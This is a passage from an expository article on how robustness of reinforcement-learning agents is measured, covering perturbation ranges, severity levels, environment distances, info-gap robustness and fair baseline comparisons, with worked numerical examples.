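Ayabe and colleagues used both strengths on Ant, because they reduced the strength to 0.3 for a later experiment. This makes it possible to check whether the order of the offline algorithms, all trained on expert data, held as the perturbation grew:

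| Algorithm | Baseline | Random, 0.3 | Random, 0.5 | Adversarial, 0.3 | Adversarial, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 4,715 | 4,189 | 3,317 | 1,432 | −1,209 |
| BCQ | 4,511 | 4,127 | 3,102 | 1,670 | −1,129 |
| IQL | 4,175 | 3,707 | 2,851 | 1,966 | −1,503 |

Under random factors, the agents rank in the same order at both strengths as they do at baseline. Under adversarial factors, IQL goes from first at 0.3 to last at 0.5. Returns varied a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of 1,000 to 1,800 points in the adversarial tests. Averaging over 1,000 episodes removes most of that noise, but it doesn't show how much retraining the algorithms would change the returns, so IQL's fall may not be a stable property of the algorithm.

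When Ayabe and colleagues say that the relative order of the methods stayed consistent, they are comparing the two kinds of training data, not different perturbation strengths. Even between the two kinds of data, the order is only partly consistent. At a strength of 0.3, TD3+BC has the highest return under attack with both kinds on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but the order of BCQ and IQL depends on the kind of data.

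### Severity levels in RobustRLlib

The main test in RobustRLlib covers a wider set of magnitudes. Its grid has 220 altered environments, half of them for online agents and half for offline ones. Each altered environment changes one factor, such as gravity or friction, and the agents also run in the baseline environment. For each factor, Chen and colleagues sort the settings into four levels, from mildest to most severe. The table gives some of the levels, with each setting as a multiple of the usual value:

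| Factor and task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearing: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 1 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 0.2 | 1 ± 0.3 | 1 ± 0.4 |
| Gearing: U-shaped maze | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Gearing: open maze | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Gearing: arm reaching for a target | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Gravity: lunar lander | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.75, 1.25 |
| Surface friction: car racing | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7 |

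Averaged over tasks, the robust methods score higher than the standard ones at all four levels, so the order of the two groups doesn't depend on severity within this range, unlike in Ayabe and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments. But the robust methods' lead narrows from 10.3 points to 5.1, while both groups' scores fall.

The robust methods' lead can narrow even if both groups lose the same share of their score. Suppose the standard group's score fell from 50 to 25 and the robust group's from 60.3 to 30.1. The lead would shrink from 10.3 to 5.1, but the robust group would still be about 20% ahead. Robust training may also help less under conditions far from those it covered. On the three walking and running tasks, one of the strongest methods, a form of domain randomization, trained with gravity, body shape and gearing between 0.9 and 1.1 times their usual values, so its training range ended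 at the mildest test level.

Even when the order of two groups is stable, individual methods can also change places within them. The method that leads its group at the mildest level could come last in it at the most severe. Chen and colleagues ran separate Hopper tests on different kinds of perturbation, and they caution that the ranking of methods in these tests depends on the task and the specific perturbation. The tests often use a single magnitude. For example, the fixed change to the gearing is always 0.8, a second-level change in the main test, so the method that comes first there might not be the best at 0.6.

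#### What a level measures

Chen and colleagues say that the levels order the settings by distance from the usual value. This is true of the three walking and running tasks, where each level is 0.1 further from the usual value than the last. In other tasks, settings at equal distances sometimes fall in different levels. For the lunar lander, gravity at 1.15 is in level 2 and gravity at 0.85 is in level 3, although both differ from the usual value by 0.15. In car racing, friction at 1.2 is in level 2 and friction at 0.8 is in level 3. The lower friction may well be harder, since a slippery track is harder to drive on. But if testers order settings by how badly agents do on them, scores will fall from level to level partly because of that ordering.

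How far a perturbed setting is from the original depends on the scale. For the arm reaching for a target, doubling the gearing is the most severe setting because 2 is further from 1 than 0.1 is. As a ratio, though, doubling is the smallest of the four changes, since even the mildest setting, 0.4, divides the gearing by 2.5. Other perturbations have no such distance, as in both mazes, where an adversary alters the agent's actions in one of several ways, such as pushing against the chosen action or rotating it. Pushing against the action is in the mildest level in the U-shaped maze and the most severe in the open one.

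The same level also represents different amounts of change in different tasks. The mildest gearing setting in the open maze, 0.4, is a larger change than the most severe setting in the U-shaped maze, 0.6. Online agents run in the U-shaped maze and offline agents in the open one, so the two groups undergo very different amounts of change at level 1. Comparisons within either group don't have this problem, because every agent in the group is tested under the same settings.

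An average over the perturbation levels depends on where the test points lie. In car racing, four of the six friction settings are below the usual value and two are above it, so an agent that handles slippery tracks well has an advantage in the average over one that handles extra grip well.

### Where the baseline environment lies

All these magnitudes are measured from a baseline environment, so changing the baseline changes every one of them, even if the test environments stay the same. Mankowitz and colleagues tried changing the baseline. In their main experiments, all the agents acted in one training environment, and the robust agents also used two altered versions of it when updating their estimates of future reward. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the training pole was 0.5 meters long, and the test poles were 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 meters long. The standard agent, which had trained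 only on the 0.5-meter pole, was tested on poles at least four times as long and did much worse than the robust agents.

Mankowitz and colleagues had used the smallest value for the training environment to highlight how well robust policies cope with increasingly large changes. They then repeated the experiment with the middle and largest values. The closer the training environment was to the test environments, the better the standard agent did. On the cart task, it came to perform comparably to the robust agents. On the pendulum task, the robust agents still did much better than the standard agent when training used the middle value.

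The distances explain most of this difference. The table uses the smallest and largest training values:

| Task | Test values | Largest distance from the smallest training value | Largest distance from the largest training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 | 1.8 (from 0.5) | 0.2 (from 2.1) |
| Pendulum | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 0.7 (from 1.0) | 0.5 (from 1.2) |

Moving the baseline on the cart task puts the test poles within about 10% of the training pole. On the pendulum task, every test value is still at least 25% above the largest training value, so the standard agent faces a substantial change.

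The robust agents did at least as well as the standard one in every case, so moving the baseline never reversed the ranking, but it did determine whether they had a visible advantage. Someone who knows that the pole will be about 2 meters long can train a standard agent at that length and may gain little from a robust method. A robust method is more useful to someone who can't train near the conditions the agent will face.

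An average over an even grid also depends on where the baseline lies in the range. In the hardest walker test in RRLS, the usual friction is 0.7, and only about 15% of the tested range is more slippery than that. For torso mass, about 70% of the range is lighter than usual. The average score therefore mostly reflects how the walker copes with extra grip and a lighter torso. If the usual friction were 2.0, nearly half of the same friction range would be more slippery than usual.

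## How can a perturbation range be justified?

The perturbation range can decide which agent looks more robust, so a tester needs a reason for choosing it. That requires a way to measure the size of a perturbation, and percentages are a poor guide because the same percentage change can matter for one parameter and not for another. Suppose a walker pushes sideways against the floor with at most 40% of its weight, so its feet slip only if the friction coefficient falls below about 0.4. Cutting friction by 20%, from 0.7 to 0.56, makes no difference, while halving it to 0.35 makes the walker slip at every hard push. Raising gravity by 20%, however, makes its legs carry 20% more weight at every step.

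### Physical units and percentages

Physical units are the easiest measure to interpret because an engineer can check a force in newtons or a delay in milliseconds on a real machine. But the same force can be severe for one robot and trivial for another. Zouitine and colleagues took one group of tests in RRLS from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. These tests apply force components between −3 and 3 in all six tasks. If these are newtons and the masses are in kilograms, a force of 3 is about 93% of the weight of the four-legged robot's torso, but less than 4% of the weight of the humanoid's torso.

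Delays vary in the same way. A delay of 80 milliseconds is four control steps for the humanoid in RobustRLlib and ten for Hopper, which acts every 8 milliseconds. When Chen and colleagues delayed Hopper's actions by one or two steps, its score fell by about two-thirds. They explain that a late action makes a balancing robot fall rather than just slow down.

Dividing the change in a parameter by its baseline value removes the units, but it doesn't work for wind or delay if the baseline is zero. It also treats halving as a 50% change and doubling as a 100% change, although each reverses the other.

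For random errors, the shape of the distribution matters too. On Hopper, Chen and colleagues use three kinds of observation noise with the setting 0.10. The first follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. The second is uniform between −0.10 and 0.10, which gives a standard deviation of only 0.058. The third is 10% of each reading's standard deviation, so it accounts for the difference between angles and speeds. For reward noise, they match the standard deviations at 0.5 by widening the uniform distribution to ±0.866.

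### Distances between environments

A more formal approach defines a mathematical distance between environments. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2022) studies teams of agents that keep adapting after a change, such as taxis when roads close. It defines a team as resilient if the team keeps at least a fixed share of its original return in every environment within a distance K of the original.

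One option is to count the smallest number of elementary changes that turn one environment into the other. An elementary change alters the starting state, or the outcome or reward of one action in one state. Keren and colleagues warn that this can rate very different environments as close, because a single change can turn a reward into a penalty. They therefore use a distance from earlier work by Song and colleagues, which compares states s and s′ in the two environments:

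```
d(s, s′) = max over actions a of
           { |r(s, a) − r′(s′, a)| + c × T_d(P(s, a), P′(s′, a)) }
```

Here r is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and the prime marks the changed environment. T_d is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. The constant c, between 0 and 1, weights differences in the next states. The distance between the environments is the sum of d over all pairs of corresponding states.

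Take a made-up taxi with only one action in each state. It drives from a junction to a destination for a reward of −1, drops off its passenger for 20, and then receives zero forever. If a toll changes the driving reward to −2, the distance between the environments is 1. If a wall instead keeps the taxi at the junction, where it receives −1 at every attempt, the calculation for c = 0.5 is:

```
finished state vs blocked junction:   x = 1 + 0.5x, so x = 2
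destination vs blocked junction:      |20 − (−1)| + 0.5 × 2 = 22
junction vs blocked junction:         0 + 0.5 × 22 = 11
```

The other corresponding states are identical, so the total distance is 11. Counting elementary changes gives 1 for both the toll and the wall. The state distance differs between them by an amount that depends on c. With c = 0.9, the wall's distance is 27 and the toll's is still 1.

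If c equals the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed, the best attainable discounted return from a state can't change by more than that state's distance. In the example, the best return from the junction falls from 9 to −2, a drop of exactly 11.

This limit applies to the best policy in each environment, so it doesn't limit how much reward a frozen agent can lose. If a perturbation sends the taxi down a different street with the same rewards and the same connections, the distance is zero, but an agent that has only learned what to do on the original street may fail on the new one. Conversely, a wall on a road that the agent never takes increases the distance but doesn't change the agent's reward. The distance also grows tenfold if a designer multiplies every reward by ten. Calculating it requires every transition probability, which is practical for a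 small grid of streets but not for a walker with continuous positions and speeds.

### The amount of change and the damage it does

The battery task described earlier shows that the size of a change can be a poor predictor of its effect. Even the strongest blur changed the camera images by only 13%, but it reduced the performance of Chen and colleagues' vision-language-action model by two-thirds, while a much larger change in brightness barely reduced it.

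This is probably because brighter or darker images still show the edges of the battery and its slot, while blur removes the detail that the policy needs to find them. A measure based on pixel changes would rank these perturbations in the wrong order. However, this result comes from one policy on one task. The score also only compares the joints' movements with a demonstration, so high retention doesn't guarantee that the battery went in.

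The most damaging kind of perturbation also varies between tasks. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained PPO to play the piano with simulated hands. Errors in the actions and in the hands' starting positions reduced its reward most, while changes in gravity and friction generally did less harm. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Hopper and the pushing arm, changed dynamics did the most damage. Both results depend on the perturbation magnitudes the testers chose.

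A tester who cares about damage could train a reference agent and define a perturbation's size by how much it lowers that agent's return. Two perturbations would be the same size if each reduced the return by, say, 30%. This puts blur, gravity and delay on one scale that reflects their effect on behavior.

However, the scale then depends on the reference agent's weaknesses. If that agent slips easily, a mild loss of friction counts as severe. The method becomes circular if the reference agent is also being tested, because it loses 30% of its reward under every perturbation by construction, so the results can't show which perturbations it handles badly.

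Using several reference agents from outside the comparison reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers could instead measure a perturbation's size by how much it lowers the best attainable return, which depends on the task and not on one agent's policy. Estimating that return takes much more training, and the measure would count a perturbation as small if an ideal policy could adapt to it, even if every existing agent fails.

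### A uniform range depends on the parameter

Spreading the tests uniformly over a range is not a neutral choice, because where the tests fall depends on how the parameter is written. Suppose gravity varies from 0.5 to 2 times its usual value. Drawing the multiplier uniformly puts a third of the tests below the usual gravity, because the interval from 0.5 to 1 is a third of the full range. Drawing its logarithm uniformly puts half of them there, because halving and doubling then count equally. Drawing its reciprocal uniformly puts two-thirds there.

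This can change which agent wins. Let agent L earn 2,800 whenever gravity is below its usual value and 1,600 whenever it is above, while agent M earns 2,100 everywhere:

| Quantity drawn uniformly | Tests below usual gravity | Average return of L | Average return of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1/3 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Logarithm of the multiplier | 1/2 | 2,200 | 2,100 |
| Reciprocal of the multiplier | 2/3 | 2,400 | 2,100 |

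The worst-case return doesn't have this problem if the tests cover the whole range, because it depends on which environments are in the range, not on how often each occurs. L's worst case is 1,600 in every row.

The choice of scale can substantially change how much of a published range falls below the usual value. In RRLS, Hopper's friction runs from 0.1 to 3.0, with a usual value of 1.0. About 31% of that range is below the usual value on an even grid, which Zouitine and colleagues use, compared with about 68% on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale isn't automatically fairer, because it gives equal weight to halving and doubling whether or not they are equally likely where the agent will work.

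### Grounds for choosing a range

#### Measured variation

If an agent will control a real machine, the best evidence for a perturbation range is how much conditions vary in use. Chen and colleagues gathered some of this evidence for the battery task. Logs from the real robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians, which both match the second of the four levels in their test. A test that stopped at the first level would have been easier than ordinary operation. The third and fourth levels show what happens if conditions get worse.

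The logs also show that the robot's ordinary delay, 83 milliseconds, is two levels away from the baseline environment, where retention equals 1. Part of the loss at level 2 therefore comes from running on the real hardware at all. Someone who wants to know how further delays would affect this robot should measure the loss from that delay instead.

A single operating point also doesn't define a range, so a tester would need logs from several robots, on different days and with different loads. The range could then cover the middle 95% of the recorded delays. The tester could also weight an average by how often each delay occurs in the logs, rather than assume an arbitrary uniform distribution. But logs can't cover conditions that no robot has encountered yet, so a tester may have good reason to go beyond the recorded range.

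#### Engineering tolerances

Before any robot is in use, a tester can take ranges from the specifications of its parts. If a manufacturer guarantees a motor's torque to within 10%, the tester can reasonably vary the torque from 0.9 to 1.1 times its usual value. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, warn that manufacturing tolerances may make a controller trained on one robot unstable on others of the same type.

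Specifications usually describe new parts, so the tester has to allow for wear separately. They also don't cover the floor or the load. When tolerances are combined, their extremes may rarely occur together. If three parts vary independently and each is near the weak end of its tolerance in one robot out of 20, all three will be near the weak end in only one robot out of 8,000. A worst-case test over every combination of tolerances would score the agent on that robot, which may be right for a surgical robot but excessive for a toy.

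#### Ranges from earlier papers

Many testers reuse a published range. This makes results comparable across papers and stops authors from choosing a range that favors their own method. But reuse doesn't justify the original choice.

Zouitine and colleagues based the ranges in RRLS on earlier experiments with M2TD3 and RARL. Some of these ranges are oddly placed. HalfCheetah's torso can be 98% lighter than usual but only 10% heavier. Hopper's usual torso mass is 3.53, but its range runs from 0.1 to 3.0. The baseline environment therefore lies outside the test range, and every torso in the hardest test is at least 15% lighter than usual.

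The force limits from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* were originally a training setting. The paper explains that an adversary with no strength gives ordinary training, a stronger one concentrates training on worse episodes, and an unreasonably strong one can always prevent success. This reasoning helps to choose a useful strength for training, but it isn't based on the forces a robot will meet in use.

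Chen and colleagues also borrow ranges, but from work on real robots. For one Hopper test they adapted the settings of OmniH2O, a system for controlling humanoid robots. The result hardly overlaps with RRLS on body mass, although both suites test a simulated robot of the same design:

| Hopper test | Mass, relative to usual | Friction, relative to usual |
|---|---|---|
| RRLS, hardest set | 0.03 to 0.85 (torso) | 0.1 to 3.0 |
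| RobustRLlib, adapted from OmniH2O | 0.81 to 1.17 (links) | 0.38 to 1.06 |

An agent that copes with a very light torso and one that copes with small errors in mass could each look robust in one of these tests and fragile in the other. The OmniH2O range is better supported because it comes from a system built for physical robots. However, although it helped to train a humanoid, it isn't a measurement of how much the humanoid's mass varies, and there is no particular reason it should suit a one-legged hopper.

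Chen and colleagues use the borrowed ranges as a reference point for their humanoid tests. Of the 31 test conditions, six lie inside the ranges, eighteen on their boundary and five beyond them. The other two are unperturbed flat and rough ground. For example, friction varies from 0.2 to 1.1 in training and drops to 0.1 in the tests beyond that range, while delay varies from 20 to 60 milliseconds in training and rises to 80 in the tests. Readers can see whether an agent fails within the ranges used to train some of the agents or only outside them.

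#### Ranges tuned to separate the methods

A tester can also adjust the range until the methods give different results. Ayabe and colleagues did something similar when they chose their attack strength based on where some agents' losses leveled off. This avoids ranges where every method does well or every method fails, just as exam setters drop questions that everyone or nobody gets right.

But a range chosen this way depends on which agents the tester happened to try, and the gap it produces may not exist under the conditions that matter to a user. An author can also try several ranges and report the one in which a new method has its largest lead. It is safer to tune the range on agents left out of the final comparison, then publish the results for the rejected ranges as well.

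### Reporting tolerance instead

Every way of justifying a perturbation range has weaknesses, so a tester might prefer to report tolerance, the largest perturbation at which an agent still earns a required return. The tester increases the perturbation until the return falls below that level, without having to choose an upper limit in advance.

#### Stability margins

Control engineers have long measured tolerance with stability margins. One of these, the gain margin, is the range of factors by which the effect of a controller's commands can be multiplied before the system becomes unstable and its errors grow without limit. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated these margins for a well-known example by John Doyle, a small system whose controller receives only noisy readings of part of the system's state. With the optimal controller, the system stays stable only for factors between 0.9802 and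 1.0007, so an actuator 0.1% stronger than expected would destabilize it.

They then searched for a controller by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. The best one had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and remained stable for factors between 0.9633 and 1.0109. It would therefore pass any test in the baseline environment but fail if the motor were 2% stronger, which is well within the 10% guarantee in the example above.

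In Venkataraman and Seiler's second system, a simplified flexible aircraft, controllers with similar costs in the baseline environment differed widely in how much perturbation they tolerated. Across 25 training runs, the cost ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085. The disk margin, a number m such that the system is stable for every factor from 1/m to m, ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. Some controllers could therefore withstand a change of about 30%, and others barely more than 1%. When Venkataraman and Seiler added random errors of up to 40% to the commands in training, both the margins and the baseline cost increased.

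Stability is a natural requirement because an unstable system is useless for almost any purpose. But a reinforcement-learning agent's return often falls gradually as the perturbation grows, so someone has to decide how much return is enough.

#### Info-gap theory and robust satisficing

Yakov Ben-Haim developed this idea into a general method for decisions, which he set out in *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2001). It is meant for severe uncertainty, where nobody can give reliable probabilities. The decision-maker starts with a best estimate and surrounds it with sets U(α) that grow as α, the horizon of uncertainty, increases. The robustness of an option q for a required return R is then

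```
robustness(q, R) = the largest α such that q returns at least R
                   in every environment in U(α)
```

For an agent and a single perturbed parameter, robustness is the agent's tolerance to changes in that parameter. Robust satisficing means choosing the option with the greatest robustness. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice when probabilities are unknown.

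The method replaces the choice of a range with the choice of a required return, and either choice can determine which agent ranks higher. The curves of agents A and B from the earlier section on summary measures cross at a magnitude of about 0.24 and a return of about 1,817. A tester who wants B to win can therefore report the worst case over a range that extends past 0.24, or the tolerance for a required return below 1,817.

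The change still helps if the user knows the performance requirement better than the perturbation range. A delivery company may know that a robot has to cover 2 kilometers per hour to be worth running, but not know how slippery the pavements will be.

Robust satisficing also needs a distance when more than one parameter varies. Suppose agent P fails when gravity rises by 15% or friction falls by 0.5, and agent Q fails when gravity rises by 30% or friction falls by 0.2, with no interaction between the two parameters. If the horizon grows by 1% of gravity and 0.01 of friction at each step, P fails at step 15 and Q at step 20, so Q is more robust. If it grows by 1% of gravity and 0.02 of friction, P still fails at step 15 but Q fails at step 10, so P is more robust. The ranking therefore depends on how changes in gravity are scaled against changes in friction, which raises all the earlier difficulties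 of comparing the two.

#### Sniedovich's criticism

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap theory in several papers, including *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), because its measure of robustness is local. He argues that searching outward from an estimate shows only how an option performs near that estimate. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be badly wrong, so the region around it may be the wrong one to search.

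In a hypothetical example, two walkers have a baseline friction of 0.7. The first meets the requirement for friction from 0.5 to 0.9, so its tolerance is 0.2. The second meets it from 0.55 to 3.0, but its tolerance is only 0.15 because it fails when friction drops below 0.55. Over the range in RRLS, from 0.1 to 4.0, the first walker meets the requirement in about 10% of the range, despite its larger tolerance, and the second in about 63%.

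Defenders of info-gap theory reply that the horizon has no upper limit, so the analysis isn't confined to small errors. This doesn't answer the objection, because the search stops at the first failure and conditions beyond it don't affect the result.

A better reply is that even a poor estimate is often the best information available, and an option that fails close to it is hard to recommend. The strength of this argument depends on where the estimate comes from. Searching around a robot's measured mass makes sense, but the argument is much weaker for a floor friction that a programmer chose as a default.

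Sniedovich also argues that info-gap robustness is a version of Wald's worst-case rule, not a new theory. Ben-Haim and his colleagues answer that the worst-case rule requires knowing the worst case, while robust satisficing requires only a performance requirement. Both points have some merit. In the example of A and B, both methods use the same curve. With the worst-case rule, a user chooses a perturbation size and reads off the reward. With robust satisficing, the user chooses a required reward and reads off the largest perturbation at which it is still met. A user may have the information for only one of these methods.

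When testing agents, a tester can avoid much of the problem with locality by reporting the whole interval in which an agent meets the requirement, in physical units, instead of one distance. "Friction from 0.55 to 3.0" is more useful than "0.15", and it doesn't depend on the baseline of 0.7. The tester should keep testing past the first failure, in case the agent succeeds again further out. Users can compare the interval with their own conditions. If a policy works with delays of up to 120 milliseconds, it suits a robot with a measured delay of 83 milliseconds, and the owner of a slower robot can use the same figure without a new test.

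## What must be held equal when two agents are compared?

A degradation curve or a tolerance describes one agent. To show that a training method makes agents more robust, a researcher also needs a baseline agent trained without the method. The two agents often differ in other ways, such as learning algorithm, training conditions, training length or memory, and any of these differences could explain a gap between their curves.

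### The baseline agent

Most robust methods add a mechanism to an existing algorithm, the base learner. Chen and colleagues calculate two gains for each family of robust methods in their main test. The paired gain is a method's score minus the score of its own base learner, averaged over the family. The pooled gain is the family's mean score minus the mean of all six standard algorithms in the test. Both are in points on their anchored scale:

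| Family of robust methods | Paired gain | Pooled gain | Methods in the paired gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 | 9.5 | 3 of 3 |
| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 | 9.6 | 2 of 3 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1 of 3 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 | 7.6 | 1 of 2 |
| Offline, generative models | 2.5 | 9.8 | 3 of 3 |

The generative methods learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, and train the policy on futures that the model generates. All three build on IQL, and the same three methods enter both figures. The pooled gain therefore splits into two parts:

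```
pooled gain = (family − base learner) + (base learner − pool)
    9.8     =           2.5           +          7.3
```

IQL alone scores 7.3 points above the pool, about three quarters of the pooled gain. The generative models add only 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Some of IQL's 7.3-point lead may come from how the comparison was set up. The pool includes PPO and SAC, which learn online and ran on a partly different set of tasks. Also, on two of the six offline tasks, IQL's own baseline return defines a score of 100.

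The paired and pooled gains for methods that change the data are calculated from different sets of methods. The paired gain of −0.1 comes from RSC-IQL alone, which rewrites recorded transitions to weaken misleading correlations. The pooled gain of 7.6 also includes RAMBO, which trains SAC on short sequences from a learned model and adjusts that model to make things harder for the policy. If IQL is 7.3 points above the pool, RSC-IQL is about 7.2 above it, so RAMBO must be about 8.0 above it for the two to average 7.6.

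So the rewriting adds nothing to IQL in this test. The figures don't show what RAMBO's mechanism adds, because the test did not include its base learner on its own. MOPO, one of the six standard algorithms, would be a closer comparison for RAMBO than the pool, because it also trains SAC on short sequences from a learned model, but it lowers the reward where the model is uncertain.

A paired gain helps a researcher test whether a mechanism works. For choosing which agent to use, the agents' own scores are more useful, since a strong base learner with a useless mechanism can still beat a weak one with a good mechanism.

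A method that improves one base learner may also fail to improve another. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) added EPOpt, which trains only on the lowest-scoring fraction of episodes, to the standard algorithms A2C and PPO. EPOpt improved performance in altered environments only when combined with PPO, on tasks with continuous actions, and with one of the two network designs they tried. However, when Mankowitz and colleagues built their worst-case update into a second algorithm, SVG, the robust version did significantly better than standard SVG on both tasks they tried.

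### Practice inside, at the edge of and beyond the test range

An agent may do well under a perturbation because it met similar ones in training. To account for this, Packer and colleagues made three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. In the Deterministic version, the physical parameters keep their default values. In the Random version, each episode draws every parameter uniformly from an interval around its default. In the Extreme version, every parameter lies above or below that interval. An agent trained on the Random version has to interpolate when tested on new draws from the same intervals, and to extrapolate when tested on the Extreme version.

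Extrapolation was harder, as expected, but plain A2C and PPO surprisingly generalized better than the versions with special mechanisms. Packer and colleagues observe that simply training on varied environments can produce agents that handle similar variations. They call such a PPO agent "vanilla", but Chen and colleagues would call it DR-PPO and count it as a robust method. Whether robust methods beat standard ones can therefore depend on whether agents trained on varied environments are classed as robust or standard.

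Chen and colleagues' main test includes DR-SAC, the SAC agent trained with domain randomization. On the three walking and running tasks, its training range ran from 0.9 to 1.1, which are also the mildest test values. Six of the 24 altered settings per task are therefore at the edge of that range, and the other 18 are beyond it. DR-SAC was not trained on most of the test values, but unlike plain SAC, it was trained on changes to the same three parameters.

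The agents' training experience differed more in the humanoid test. DR-PPO and two other methods trained with randomized conditions, while PPO and RAMU-PPO trained only in the baseline environment. Most of the perturbed test conditions lie inside the reference ranges or on their boundary, so an average over all the conditions would mostly reward agents for having trained with randomization. Chen and colleagues instead compute the performance score from the five conditions beyond the ranges, such as links with 1.5 times their usual mass when training went up to 1.3 times. This is fairer, but an agent trained on masses up to 1.3 times the usual value is still closer to the test condition than one trained only on the usual mass.

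#### Is knowing the range an unfair advantage?

A standard agent could also have trained over the range of perturbations if someone had supplied it, so comparing it with an agent that knows the range partly measures the difference in information. The user may not know the range either. But domain randomization needs a range as input, just as offline learning needs recorded data, and Mankowitz and colleagues note that practitioners often have significant domain knowledge they can use to choose the training perturbations.

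What must be held equal depends on what the user knows about how conditions will vary. An engineer who knows that motors vary by 10% has no reason to withhold that variation from any agent in training, so the baseline should be a standard learner trained over the same 10% range. If nobody can say how conditions will vary, the test should include kinds of perturbation that none of the agents trained on.

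A made-up example shows how much an unequal comparison can hide. The figures are average returns over the test range:

| | Trained in the baseline environment only | Trained over a range of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Standard learner with a robust mechanism | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The robust agent in the right-hand column scores 700 higher than the standard agent in the left-hand column. But varied training alone improves the standard learner by 600, so the mechanism adds only 100.

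Mankowitz and colleagues ran a control of this kind. Their robust agents drew on three versions of the simulator, so the team also trained the standard algorithm with one copy acting in each version, averaging the learning errors. The robust agents still did significantly better on both tasks tested, so the worst-case update contributed something beyond the variety of the training conditions.

### Training length and tuning

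Chen and colleagues trained PPO for 2 million environment steps but gave ATLA, which adds an adversary that alters PPO's observations, about 5 million. They explain that this is ATLA's official configuration, and that the original ATLA paper compared it with PPO at the same two budgets. Reusing these budgets keeps the new results comparable with the old ones but repeats the imbalance, so some of ATLA's advantage over PPO could come from training two and a half times as long.

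The remedy is to train the baseline agent for longer as well. Mankowitz and colleagues gave their standard agent three times as many episodes as the robust ones, because each robust update used three simulated outcomes. The extra training didn't improve the standard agent's performance under perturbation and sometimes reduced it, which they attribute to overfitting to the baseline environment. This result makes it less likely that longer training explains ATLA's gains, but the experiment used a different algorithm and only two tasks.

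Training budgets can also be equal in one unit and unequal in another. In Chen and colleagues' test, SAC gets 1 million steps because it learns more from each step than PPO does. On the walker, these took 1.6 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for PPO's 2 million. Among the offline methods, RFQI makes half as many updates as most of the others, but each update uses 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 256, so it processes about twice as much data. Researchers should equalize whatever is scarce for the user, usually interaction time on a real robot and computing time in a simulator.

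Unequal tuning can also favor one agent. Chen and colleagues use the same learning rate, 0.0003, for PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. For ATLA-SA, an extended version of ATLA, they use a different rate for each task in the network that estimates future reward. These settings probably come from the original ATLA configuration, but they suggest that someone put more effort into tuning ATLA-SA for each task.

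The more serious problem is tuning on the test perturbations. Mankowitz and colleagues trained their robust agent on three pendulum lengths, setting the longest to 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 meters, and tested it at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. The agent did better as the longest training pendulum approached the test lengths. They were studying how the training set matters, but an author who tried several training sets and reported only the one with the best test results would be using the test to train the agent. Tuning on separate perturbations avoids this.

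The same applies to choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true expected return of 2,000, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 100. The highest of the ten measurements will average about 2,154. Chen and colleagues use the final checkpoint for every method except RFQI, for which they keep the original rule of reporting the best checkpoint. If that rule relies on noisy returns, it gives RFQI a small advantage.

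### Memory and adaptation

Memory can give a frozen policy a large advantage. The walker from an earlier section couldn't tell a normal floor from a slippery one. Its careful gait earned 2,200 on the normal floor and 2,000 on the slippery one, and its fast gait earned 3,000 on the normal floor. A walker with memory could start carefully, detect how much its feet slip over the first 100 of 1,000 steps, and speed up if the floor is normal. If reward accumulates evenly, it earns 220 + 2,700 = 2,920 on the normal floor and 2,000 on the slippery one. Its maximum regret is 80, compared with 400 for the best fixed gait.

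On Hopper, ATLA-SA's policy uses the last 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds, which can help it infer a lasting perturbation, while PPO's policy uses only the current observation. ATLA-SA also trains against an adversary, with a penalty for changing its actions sharply when an observation changes slightly, and it trains for longer. Its gain over PPO combines the effects of all four differences. Isolating the adversary's contribution would require a PPO agent with the same memory, penalty and number of training steps.

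The test rules also affect agents with memory. Packer and colleagues tested RL², whose agents carry their memory across several episodes in the same environment. Clearing the memory after every episode removes most of what such an agent is designed to use, while keeping it through 20 episodes lets the agent practice 19 times before the last one. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on how long the real robot will work under the same conditions. Memory doesn't guarantee a better result, since the RL² agents were hard to train and did worse than the others with the same training resources.

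Testers can also add memory outside the policy. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested frozen agents with filters that process each observation before the policy receives it, including one that averages the last three observations. They scored each agent by the area under its return curve, divided by the area for the same agent without an attack or filter. When an attack altered the observations of a SAC agent landing a spacecraft, the averaging filter raised the score from 0.59 to 0.75. For a SAC agent driving on a highway, the same attack did no harm, but the filter lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.53. Since the filter works with any policy, a fair comparison of training methods should give it to both agents or to neither.

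### Adversaries that adapt to the agent

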